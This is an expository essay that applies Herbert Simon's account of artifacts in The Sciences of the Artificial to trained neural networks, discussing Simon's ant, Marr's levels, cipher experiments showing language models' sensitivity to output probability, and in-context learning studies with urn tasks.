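# Simon's Sciences of the Artificial Applied to Trained Neural Networks

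## Simon's account of artifacts and the parts of a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers. Programmers don't choose these numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets them by repeatedly adjusting them until the program does well on many examples. People who use the trained network often want to know why it gives the answers it does. They can explain an answer by describing the examples and what counted as doing well on them, or by tracing the program's arithmetic. This choice is older than neural networks and arises for anything that some process has fitted to its surroundings, such as a clock, a company, or an animal.

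Herbert A. Simon (1996) gave the choice its best-known form in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969. Simon was an American economist and psychologist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. The book is about things that are as they are because some purpose has shaped them to fit an environment.

### The artifact as an interface

For Simon, whether an artifact does its job depends on a relation among three things: the goal, the character of the artifact and the environment in which it performs. A clock's goal is to tell time, and it consists of gears and a spring or weight. How well a clock works also depends on where it is used. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston and useless in an Arctic winter, while a clock for finding longitude at sea needs delicate properties that a mantelpiece clock does not.

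Simon calls an artifact's substance and organization its inner environment, and the surroundings in which it operates its outer environment. The artifact is the "interface" between the two, and it serves its purpose when they suit each other. A theory of the airplane has to cover the engine, the air at different altitudes, and the movement of a wing through that air. A theory of the bird has the same parts, so the account doesn't require a human maker.

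The division is useful because one can often leave half of it out. Many Arctic animals have white fur, usually explained by the fact that white animals are harder to see against snow. Someone who had looked only at the snow could have predicted the color while knowing very little about the animals: that they are often hostile to one another, that they use their eyes, and that some process adapts them to where they live. Simon points out that the remark about snow becomes an explanation only when one adds that process, whether natural selection or some equivalent mechanism.

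Economists reason about companies in much the same way. If they know only that a firm maximizes profit, they can often predict how it will change its prices in response to a sales tax on its products, without knowing in detail how anyone in the firm makes decisions. Rationality plays the role here that natural selection plays in the fur example.

Systems with very different insides can therefore behave similarly. Simon's examples include airplanes and birds, dolphins and tuna, and weight-driven and battery-driven clocks. His extreme case is the digital computer, whose behavior depends on almost nothing about what its parts are made of, as long as it works properly. In other cases, the environment can be ignored instead. A good ship's chronometer keeps time whatever the sea is doing, so a sailor can predict its reading without considering the waves.

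### The ant on the beach

The book's third chapter opens with an ant crossing a beach. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, and stops to meet another ant on its way home. Its path looks irregular and hard to describe when drawn on paper. Simon imagines showing the unlabeled drawing to a friend, who might take it for the path of a skier on a rocky slope, a sloop beating upwind, or even a student searching for a geometry proof. The bends come from the beach, because the ant knows roughly where home lies but cannot see far, and deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Another small creature with the same home might well take nearly the same route.

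From this he hypothesizes that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple," and that the "apparent complexity of its behavior over time" is "largely a reflection of the ..." around it. He then restates the hypothesis with "human beings" in place of "an ant."

With the phrase "viewed as a behaving system", Simon grants that an ant is very complicated at the level of cells and molecules, but claims that this detail has little to do with where it walks. The word "largely" allows for influences besides the beach. Simon also calls the hypothesis empirical. His test is to give an ant-sized machine a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going round what it cannot climb, and see whether its path resembles the ant's.

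The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) quoted the ant passage as a prime example of science setting out to distort reality and then accepting the distortion as a "complete and exhaustive" account. The charge seems unfair to the part about the ant, because Simon openly left out the cells and proposed a test that his hypothesis could fail. It has more force against the part about people. Simon limited his evidence to thinking and set aside the whole person, "glands and viscera" included, out of prudence, but he added that he believed the hypothesis held for the whole person too.

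### Where the inner system shows through

Because real materials obey natural laws, a designed system can't always adapt completely to its task, and designers often have to settle for meeting their objectives approximately. When that happens, Simon says, the properties of the inner system "show through". The system's behavior then depends partly on the task and partly on what he calls its limiting properties, the features of its makeup that stop it from adapting fully.

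One of Simon's examples is an electric motor that drives the sliding bed of a planing machine back and forth. Lugs on the bed trip a lever that reverses the motor, so a record of the reversals would mostly measure the distance between the lugs. But if a task calls for a quicker reversal than the motor is capable of, the electromagnetic and mechanical laws that govern the motor determine how fast it reverses, and the record begins to contain information about the motor. Similarly, a bridge in ordinary use is a smooth, level surface for vehicles, and people learn the physical properties of its materials only by overloading it. Even then, they learn about the parts that most limited its performance, so when a bridge gives way at a weld, an engineer learns about the weld and very little about the sound girders.

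For Simon, a science of artificial things is possible because of these failures. In the preface to the second edition, he says the real difficulty is how anyone can make empirical claims about systems that would have been quite different in other circumstances. He had first met this problem some forty years earlier, when he studied administration. A good administrator, like a good actor, plays the role well, so a description of the performance risks becoming a description of the play. The "economic man" of the textbooks is the perfect actor, and we can learn from his conduct only what his environment required of him, not how he thinks. Simon answers that the empirical content comes from "the inabilities of the behavioral system to adapt perfectly to its environment".

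That claim is too strong if taken literally. The color of snow is an empirical matter, and so are the prices that a market will bear. But these are facts about the surroundings, and learning more about the animal than the snow already implies requires a case where the animal doesn't match the snow. In *Models of Environment*, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2016) adds a reason to care about such cases. The inner architecture constrains adaptation and stays the same across environments, so it is relevant to behavior in all of them, whereas knowledge of one environment helps only in that environment.

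### A puzzle and what it reveals about the solver

To see how much of the inner system shows through in human thought, Simon turned to a puzzle that he had studied with Allen Newell, his collaborator of many years. Each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the sum has to come out right:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
  ------
  ROBERT
```

There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. A computer that tested ten of them a second would need about a hundred hours to test them all (the book gives ten hours, by mistake). A person who took a minute over each would need years, and would soon lose track of which ones they had tried.

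People solve the puzzle anyway, because they search more cleverly. They can fill in digits from the right-hand column and abandon a line as soon as it leads to a contradiction, which by Simon's count cuts the search to 68 branches. Or they can look for whichever column is most tightly constrained, and then they hardly have to search at all:

- D is 5, so the right-hand column gives T = 0 and carries a 1. The next column adds L, L and that 1, so R is odd. In the leftmost column 5 plus G makes R, so R is more than 5. It must be 7 or 9.
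- In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again. That can happen only if E is 0 or 9, and T already has the 0. So E is 9, and R is 7.
- Two A's now have to produce a 9, which requires A = 4 and a 1 carried in from the right. So L + L + 1 is 17, and L is 8.
- The leftmost column gives G = 1. The digits 2, 3 and 6 remain for N, B and O, and of the six arrangements only one works: 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

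An observer watching the solver would learn which strategy the solver used. Otherwise, the steps depend on the structure of the problem, and a machine using the same strategy would leave the same record. The observer might also infer the limits of the solver's memory from mistakes and recoveries, and the speed of the elementary steps from their timing, but would learn nothing specific about nerve cells. Even the strategy is learned, and Simon remarks that knowledge of learned technique is sociological rather than psychological, since it concerns what people learn by growing up in a particular society.

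Simon then compared puzzles, chess, rote learning and other laboratory tasks, and found the same few inner limits in all of them. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, but only about two if anything interrupts them. They need roughly eight seconds to fix a new item in long-term memory, though an expert who already has a place for it may need only one or two seconds. An item here is a "chunk", the largest familiar unit in the material, so CAT is one chunk and QUV is three. He also proposed that memory is structured as short lists whose members can themselves be lists, and assumed that people carry out simple operations one after another, each taking on the order of a second.

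Simon's figures were approximate. The eight seconds held to within a factor of two or so. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorized nonsense syllables in the 1880s with himself as the only subject, took ten to twelve seconds for each, and American students in the 1930s took ten to fifteen. Part of Simon's case was also a prediction he had not tested. In a common type of experiment, subjects see cards that vary in color, shape, size and so on, and have to find the single property that makes a card count as a positive instance. The best strategy rules out half of the remaining properties with each card, so the number of cards needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of properties. Subjects who have about four seconds per card do much worse. Simon blamed their memory limits, and he expected people to manage the best strategy if someone taught it to them and allowed them twenty or thirty seconds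 per card.

### Memory as part of the environment

People remember an enormous amount, and if all of it belonged to the inner system, that system would hardly be simple and the list of its limits would not be so short. When Simon stated the hypothesis for human beings, he therefore chose to regard what a person has stored in memory "less as part of the organism than as part of the environment". On this view, a person adapts to what is stored in memory as they would to any other surroundings.

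An experiment on chess players gives an idea of how much Simon assigns to a person's environment. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. As Simon reports the results, masters replaced twenty or more pieces almost without error, and weak players replaced hardly any. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters did only marginally better than the weak players. The masters' advantage evidently comes from knowing a great many patterns that occur in real games, not from a special gift for mental pictures. Masters and beginners have the same basic limits, since short-term memory holds about seven chunks and storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds. Simon counts the learned patterns, which most people would call the master's skill, as part of the master's environment.

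Simon moves the line between inside and outside to suit his subject. In his chapter on economics, he draws it at the skin of the entrepreneur, so the factory counts as outside. He places the goal of profit inside, although his first chapter treats the goal as a third term, separate from the inner and outer environments. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, find a similar looseness in his work with Newell, where the "task environment" is the set of choices that a problem offers, described by the differences that matter to an agent with particular senses and a particular range of actions. Two robots in the same room can therefore have different task environments. Agre and Horswill consider this a good way to model chess or theorem-proving and want to keep some of it, but they object that it blurs the difference between agent and environment. This is a concern for anyone who claims that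 behavior reflects the environment, because the claim becomes easier to satisfy as the description of the environment includes more of the agent.

### The parts of a trained network

A neural network also has a store of what it learned in training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) divide a deep learning system, meaning a many-layered network and its training, into four components.

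The architecture is the fixed plan of the network: how many layers of simple operations it has and how each feeds the next. In symbols it is a function *f*(*x*; θ), where *x* is the input and θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers. The data are the examples. Researchers treat them as samples from a probability distribution, the training distribution. The objective is a formula, *L*(θ), that condenses the network's performance on the data into one number, which is usually a measure of error called the loss. The objective and the data together make up the training task. Last comes the learning rule, which starts from random weights and changes them step by step:

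θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇*L*(θ(old))

The gradient ∇*L* gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The rule moves every weight a small distance in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far.

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. If it gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 after "the cat sat on the", and "mat" is the next word, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. One small step of the learning rule might raise the probability to 0.21, lowering the loss to 1.56. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the rule repeats such steps over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the same network on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to questions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and the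 user supplies a prompt, the text the model responds to.

Jamie Simon and colleagues observe that researchers can record every weight and every training example. They conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity, because the components interact in ways that are hard to follow.

In Herbert Simon's terms, the architecture and the learning rule belong to the inner environment, and the data to the outer one. It is disputed whether the prompt or the setting in which people use the model is better seen as the outer environment. The weights are harder to place because they are physically inside the system but hold what it learned from the data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes them as encoding knowledge of the task and reflecting the architecture's biases and the course of the optimization. If Simon's rule that the contents of human memory count as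 environment also applies here, a good part of the weights is environment too.

The most natural way to apply Simon's ant to language models runs into the same difficulty. *From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, compares the computer to the ant and the texts to the beach. In this comparison, the computer only guesses the next word and adjusts its weights, over and over, and the complexity lies in the texts. This fits the learning procedure well. It fits the finished model less well, because the ant is still simple after crossing the beach, while the trained model, as the essay acknowledges, is enormously complex too.

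Even so, some measurements of language models look much like what the ant hypothesis predicts. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six small models of each of three quite different architectures on the same text in the same order. From the eightieth training step on, the probabilities the models gave to words in ordinary sentences correlated at 0.93 or higher, both within and across architectures. In a wider set of models, three simple quantities accounted for up to 98 percent of the variance in such probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context.

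Ordinary sentences, however, are like the bridge in ordinary use, and a high correlation over many thousands of words is compatible with sharp disagreement on a few unusual ones. The same data did show one inner difference. During training, larger models moved further away from predictions based on single-word frequencies and very short word sequences than smaller models did. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may have to rely more on such predictions because they have less capacity. That would make size a limiting property in the same sense as the motor's inability to reverse fast enough.

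There are several possible explanations for what a trained network does. The data and the objective may have required it. If many solutions fit the data equally well, the architecture and the learning rule may have favored the one the network learned. An explanation may also have to describe the mechanism that training left in the weights, regardless of how it arose.

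## The view that the training task explains the behavior

Someone who knows that an animal lives in snow can guess that it is white. Researchers who explain a network by its training task reason in much the same way. They work out what a system well adapted to the task would do, then check whether the network does it. It makes sense to start with the task because engineers wrote the objective and know at least roughly what data they used, while nobody chose the billions of weights. The method comes from cognitive science, whose researchers had to explain behavior long before they could record much of what happens in the brain.

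### Marr's levels and Anderson's rational analysis

In 1982 the computational neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying systems that process information. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, restate them for people who build such systems. The computational level covers the system's goal, its inputs and outputs, and the mathematics that expresses the goal. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that achieve the goal. The implementation level covers the hardware or software that carries out the procedures.

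*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Marr's examples, a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier enters the items in. Addition has that property, so the register's task is to add the prices, and anyone who knows this can predict the total without knowing whether the machine contains gears or a chip.

Distinguishing the levels can also clarify what a dispute is about. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss a program that learned to play Atari video games, and the complaint that it doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. The complaint could be about the objective, since the program only had to maximize its score, and the score isn't defined in terms of objects. It could equally be about the network, which may be poor at representing separate objects. An engineer would change the objective to fix the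 first problem and the architecture to fix the second.

Marr's scheme leaves out how a system came to solve its problem. Hamrick and Mohamed mention that Tomaso Poggio, who had worked with Marr, proposed adding learning as a further level. The omission matters for networks because a training task explains a network's behavior only if training adapts the network to that task. Simon's remark about snow depends on natural selection in the same way.

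In 1990, the psychologist John R. Anderson turned the computational level into a method for making predictions. In his rational analysis, the analyst specifies a mind's goal, its environment, and its computational limits, then derives the best response to that problem and compares it with what people do. Simon would have placed the environment outside the solver and the limits inside it, so Anderson's description of the problem already includes some facts about the solver.

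### The teleological approach to language models

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied Anderson's scheme to language models. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. In their version, the goal is next-word prediction, the environment is the training distribution of internet text, and the computational limits are those of the architecture. They call the approach teleological, from the Greek *telos*, a goal or end.

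McCoy and colleagues modeled their approach on evolutionary biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on buried seeds. A system can also keep traits suited to an old problem when it faces a new one. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, and humans, who walk on two, get back pain. McCoy and colleagues expected something similar when people take a system trained to predict text and use it to decode messages or do sums.

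They contrast this with the more common way of testing models, which starts from an ability that people want. Someone who wanted a model to decode messages would try it on a batch of ordinary sentences. If the model failed only on strange sentences, the tester would probably never find out, because ordinary text contains few of them. McCoy and colleagues look for such failures without opening the model or even running it first. They describe their approach, in contrast to "black box" testing, as "analyzing the factory in which the box was produced".

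They don't expect goals to explain everything about a model. They also considered only pretraining and left fine-tuning for later, reasoning that pretraining is much longer and so probably shapes the model more. That was a conjecture, and a complete account of the training task would have to cover both stages.

### Why probability could matter where it should be irrelevant

From the objective and the data, McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions:

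- A model will do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally complex tasks that are rare.
- It will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer and probability has nothing to do with it.
- It will sometimes do better when the input is probable, but this effect will be weaker and less regular.

The running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A shift of 13, usually written rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding puzzle hints and spoilers.

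A model that decodes a message should produce the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output for which the following product is largest:

P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output), the likelihood, is the probability of getting the cipher text from the plain text. P(output), the prior, is the probability of the plain text as writing, regardless of the cipher text.

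Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Suppose the sentence to be recovered is "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", which is one that McCoy and colleagues used. In rot-13 "chanted" becomes "punagrq", while "changed" would have become "punatrq", with one letter different. Let a slightly noisy decoder assign "punagrq" a likelihood of 0.90 if the word was "chanted" and 0.01 if it was "changed". On the evidence of the letters, it favors the right answer by 90 to 1. But let "chanted" also be 1,000 times less probable than "changed" in that sentence. Then the odds in favor of the right answer are

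(0.90 / 0.01) × (1 / 1,000) = 0.09 to 1

and "chanted" has a probability of only about 8 percent. The wrong word wins, although the decoder read the letters quite well. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did in fact write "changed".

If the two words had been equally probable as text, the same decoder would have been right about 99 percent of the time. A decoder that favored the right word by 10,000 to 1 would also get the unlikely sentence right, at odds of 10 to 1. With a noiseless decoder, the likelihood of "changed" is zero, so its posterior probability is zero whatever the prior.

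The training task therefore biases the model toward probable text, but this bias changes the answer only if the model decodes imperfectly, so in Simon's terms the effect depends on a limiting property. Some uncertainty might come from the environment, since people who write in cipher make mistakes and a perfect predictor of their text would allow for them. But those mistakes could hardly explain why GPT-4 failed on roughly half of all ordinary sentences.

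McCoy and colleagues do say where the decoder should be noisiest. A model has seen few examples of a rare task, so it will estimate the likelihood poorly and rely more on the prior. This is a good reason to expect trouble with rare ciphers, but it assumes a learner that needs many examples of each shift. A person who understands rot-13 can work out a shift of 12 without further examples. The frequencies in the data help predict which ciphers a model will get wrong, but they don't explain why it failed to learn the general rule.

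McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level. They claim only that the model will behave somewhat like a system that calculates a likelihood and a prior, and their argument does not require the model to make these calculations.

Ku and colleagues treat departures from the ideal solution as useful signs of what has to be explained at another level. But the analyst must first decide what the ideal is. Probability theory requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1, and the estimates researchers got from GPT-4 systematically broke rules of this kind, in ways similar to people's estimates. GPT-4 did badly by the standard of probability theory, but reproducing people's incoherent estimates could be a success for a system trained to predict what people write.

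### Eleven tasks and how the variants matched

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The models had to work with shift ciphers, Pig Latin and a cipher that replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbor on a keyboard. They also had to reverse lists of words, move misplaced articles ("a", "an" and "the") to their correct places, count, form acronyms, sort, apply a linear function, multiply three-digit numbers and give the birthdays of public figures. Most of these tasks have a short rule that works equally well for every input. The researchers chose tasks on which the models would make some mistakes so that they could study the pattern of errors.

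To vary sentence probability, they took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?". Shuffling all but the first and last words of this version gave the least probable one, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". They calculated the probabilities with GPT-2, an older language model.

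Comparing common tasks with rare ones is convincing only if the rare ones aren't simply harder. Every shift cipher takes the same operations to decode, and if any shift is easier, it should be a small one. Yet GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3 percent with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2 percent with a shift of 2. The three successful shifts were the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text.

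The researchers invented a counterpart to Pig Latin called Boar Etruscan. Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay", while Boar Etruscan adds "-uv" instead. They also compared the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)*x* + 32, with (7/5)*x* + 31, which has little practical use. They tested the two functions once with the same inputs and once with the same outputs. Finally, they asked for acronyms made from the first letters of words and acronyms made from the second letters, using the same target words and vocabulary for both.

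GPT-4 sorted words much better in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order, and mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82 percent on ascending order and 80 percent on descending order. If it had a general difficulty with doing things backwards, its score on descending order would presumably have been lower too.

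Some pairs are more closely matched in difficulty than others. People might also find second letters and reverse alphabetical order a little awkward, but it is difficult to see why anyone would find (7/5)*x* + 31 harder than (9/5)*x* + 32, or a shift of 2 harder than a shift of 3.

The table below gives GPT-4's accuracy in the main comparisons. The letter-counting figures are the ones Ku and colleagues quote, and the rest come from McCoy and colleagues.

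| What varied | Task | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output | Moving misplaced articles | 83% | 2% |
| Output | Counting letters (30 against 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Output | Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Encoding Pig Latin against Boar Etruscan | 39% | 13% |
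| Task | Acronyms from first against second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | (9/5)*x* + 32 against (7/5)*x* + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Task | Alphabetical against reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |
| Input | Encoding rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

The effect of the input was weak, as predicted, except for birthdays. No rule gives a person's birthday from their name, so a model can only have learned it from the training data, where famous people's birthdays appear more often. The task of moving articles is harder to interpret because its input and output share nearly all their words. After further experiments, McCoy and colleagues attributed the results to the output, though they were not certain.

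Two of the eleven tasks tested other predictions. A system that has never used a keyboard should struggle with the keyboard cipher, and GPT-4 scored zero even when the prompt led it through the steps. It reached 12 percent when the prompt listed the replacement for every letter. In multiplication, GPT-4 was right 46 percent of the time when the problem used digits and 17 percent when it spelled out the same numbers in alternating capitals. Training on strings of text makes this difference less strange than it would be in a calculator.

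### The pattern of the mistakes

Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places through the 26-letter alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original text, and encoding and decoding are the same function. The two tasks differ only in their texts, since decoding produces English and encoding produces a string like "Jryy, vg jnf". GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded 21 percent correctly. The complexity of the function can't explain this gap, because it is the same in both directions.

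The argument also predicts which wrong answers a model should give. McCoy and colleagues made probable sentences odd by changing single words, such as "own" to "owl" and "others" to "otters". Both models restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the correct, odd one. GPT-4 could barely decode text with a shift of 10, and it sometimes produced famous quotations instead. For one sentence about a doctor of humanities, it produced "To be or not to be, that is the question" and continued Hamlet's speech as far as "outrageous fortune". The Bayesian argument predicts such errors because, when a model can barely decode the text, every likelihood is about the same and the prior alone determines the answer.

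Similarly, when GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number was in web text (rank correlation 0.84) than with how large it was (0.70). Several models in the later version of the study did noticeably well on multiples of ten.

McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 for the journal version, published in 2024 as *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Output probability had a significant effect in every case except Claude 3 on acronyms and Gemini 1.0 on shift ciphers, where Gemini got nothing right under any condition. All five models did better on alphabetical than on reverse alphabetical order, and better on first letters than on second letters.

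Claude 3, however, decoded some rare shifts well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had a more general decoding method than the other models, although it too did best at a shift of 13. These models were all trained on broadly similar text to predict the next word, so we can't tell from the training task, described at that level of detail, which of them would find the more general method.

The shift frequencies don't fit GPT-4's performance perfectly either. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data may have contained a different mix of documents, with more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. That may well be true, but OpenAI has not published the data, so outsiders can't check.

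McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that any are impossible. Prompting GPT-4 to work step by step raised its scores on ciphers, but the same differences between cases remained. The researchers also grant that next-word prediction isn't the only objective that would produce these effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any statistical learner would probably be sensitive to the frequency of tasks. So the experiments support explaining the models' behavior by what they learned from, but they don't show that next-word prediction in particular is responsible.

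*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes a similar position, describing language models as extrapolating from priors in their training data in a direction set by the prompt. Part of its evidence is that models lose accuracy when testers replace the usual form of a task with a plausible but unusual one, such as arithmetic in base 9. The models still do better than chance, which suggests that they learned something more general than a list of familiar cases.

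### Models that reason before they answer

GPT-4's scores are from 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had also trained with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever in the model produced successful attempts at a problem. Before it answers, o1 writes out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Since its training no longer aimed only at predicting text, o1 might not have shown the effects that text prediction had on GPT-4's scores.

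In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that the effects of output probability had faded somewhat in OpenAI's o1 but were still present. Its accuracy at decoding a shift cipher rose from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. On all four tasks where they varied the probability of the output, o1 also tended to write more reasoning for improbable answers. OpenAI hid the reasoning but reported its length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

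The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared for o1. On acronyms, it got 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters. A difference may not show in scores that high, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder by having o1 sort lists in which every word began with "i" and decode sentences of lower probability. o1 again did better on the common variant of both. It also used far more tokens on the rare variant for acronyms and shift ciphers, though not for Pig Latin, sorting or linear functions.

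In their view, this fits the teleological approach. OpenAI optimized o1 for reasoning, which improved its reasoning, but probably also trained it on next-word prediction, which left it somewhat sensitive to probability. The explanation is plausible, though one might wonder what result for o1 would have counted against the approach.

By 2025 other groups were using ciphers to test reasoning models. *CipherBank* (2025) reports an average score of 57.7 over nine ciphers for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, against 18.2 for GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4 that was not trained for reasoning. R1 scored below 2 on two of the ciphers and above 70 on six others. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares the Caesar cipher with Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and is just as simple but less common in training text. OpenAI's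 reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, with the largest gain on Atbash. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did better still, so training for reasoning can't be the only way to do well on ciphers that are rare in the training data.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) examined GPT-4o's errors on shift ciphers. On plain requests to encode or decode English words, it was right 82 percent of the time with Caesar's shift of 3, 40 percent with a shift of 6 and 34 percent with a shift of 9. With nonsense words, the scores were 16, 20 and 18 percent, so the shift of 3 no longer had an advantage. Musawi and Lu conclude that GPT-4o had probably memorized how certain English words look under that shift. McCoy and colleagues had suspected that GPT-4 did the same with rot-13.

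When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o for both an answer and a computer program for the cipher, every program worked, even when the answer was wrong. They suspect that it had memorized the program too. Even if it had, GPT-4o could produce the correct rule and still fail to apply it letter by letter. The noise in the Bayesian argument therefore can't come simply from lacking the rule.

In reasoning models, the bias toward probable text can also appear in the chain of thought. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, kept reconsidering its decodings of nonsense words because they looked wrong, and often reached its token limit without giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 decoded a nonsense message correctly, but only after a long chain of thought in which it repeatedly doubted the result because it "does not make sense in English". It then failed to encode the same message in all five attempts. Musawi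 and Lu could test R1 on only this one message, so the evidence is weak. But McCoy and colleagues had already suggested that a model choosing among several lines of reasoning may prefer one that ends in a probable answer, which would produce this behavior.

Some failures on easy tasks are not embers. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that o1, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at tasks that people find easy but tedious once the tasks became large enough. The tasks varied in difficulty, not in the probability of the answer. Whatever text a system learned from, small errors add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

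In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), from the same Princeton group, used behavior to recover the prior instead of using a prior to predict behavior. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string gives no evidence for one shift over another, so the likelihood drops out of the calculation and any remaining preference comes from the prior. Like McCoy and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues treat the models only as if they were Bayesian.

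None of the three models treated all the shifts alike. Google's two Gemma 3 models concentrated on a few shifts, mostly small ones, and the larger model put most weight around a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Caesar's own shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its preferences more widely and gave more weight to large shifts. The training task easily explains why such preferences exist, since people don't write about all ciphers equally often. Explaining the differences between the models in the same way would require matching differences in their training data. But the two Gemma models belong to the same family and differ in size, which is part of the inner environment.

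## Predicting a network's outputs without looking at its weights

Researchers who train a small network on artificial data know the training distribution exactly, while outsiders who study commercial language models have to guess what was in the training data. Knowing the distribution lets researchers work out the best possible answer to any input and compare it with the network's. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did this for networks at many stages of training. They found a short formula that predicts a network's outputs from how long it has trained and how varied its data were, without using its weights. This is probably the strongest quantitative case for explaining a network without looking inside it.

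### Urns, and two ways of predicting the next ball

If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a language model will usually output the French translation of the fourth. The model's weights stay the same, so anything new it learns about the task comes from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Wurgaft and colleagues studied it with a textbook probability problem. There are D urns, each containing balls of the same few colors in different proportions. The experimenter chooses the proportions once, at random, with every mixture equally likely. To make a training sequence, the experimenter picks an urn at random and draws balls from it one at a time, putting each ball back. The network, a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models), receives the colors in order but not the identity of the urn. After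 each ball, it outputs a probability for each color the next ball could be. The number of urns, D, called the task diversity, ranged from 4 to 4,096.

The best way to predict depends on what one knows about the urns. The memorizing predictor has a table of the proportions in all D training urns. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which urn the balls probably came from, then averages the urns' proportions with those probabilities as weights. The generalizing predictor has no table and allows for any mixture at all. Its best estimate comes from counting the balls so far and adding one to the count for each color:

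P(next ball has color k) = (number of k so far + 1) / (number of balls so far + number of colors)

Suppose that training used only two urns, one with 90 percent red balls and one with 10 percent, the rest being blue. Six of the first ten balls in a new sequence are red. The first urn is 81 times as likely as the second to produce such a sequence, so the memorizing predictor gives the next ball a 0.89 probability of being red. The generalizing predictor gives it 7/12, or 0.58. The prediction of 0.89 is better if the balls came from one of the training urns, but for an unfamiliar urn, 0.58 is usually much closer to the true proportion of red balls.

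Wurgaft and colleagues defined the same two predictors for two other tasks. In linear regression, the prompt contains pairs of inputs and noisy outputs that follow a hidden linear rule. The memorizing predictor averages the training rules, weighted by how well each fits the pairs, while the generalizing predictor fits a new rule. In classification, the prompt contains labeled items followed by an unlabeled, slightly altered copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor ignores the prompt and gives the item's label from training, while the generalizing predictor copies the label of the most similar item in the prompt.

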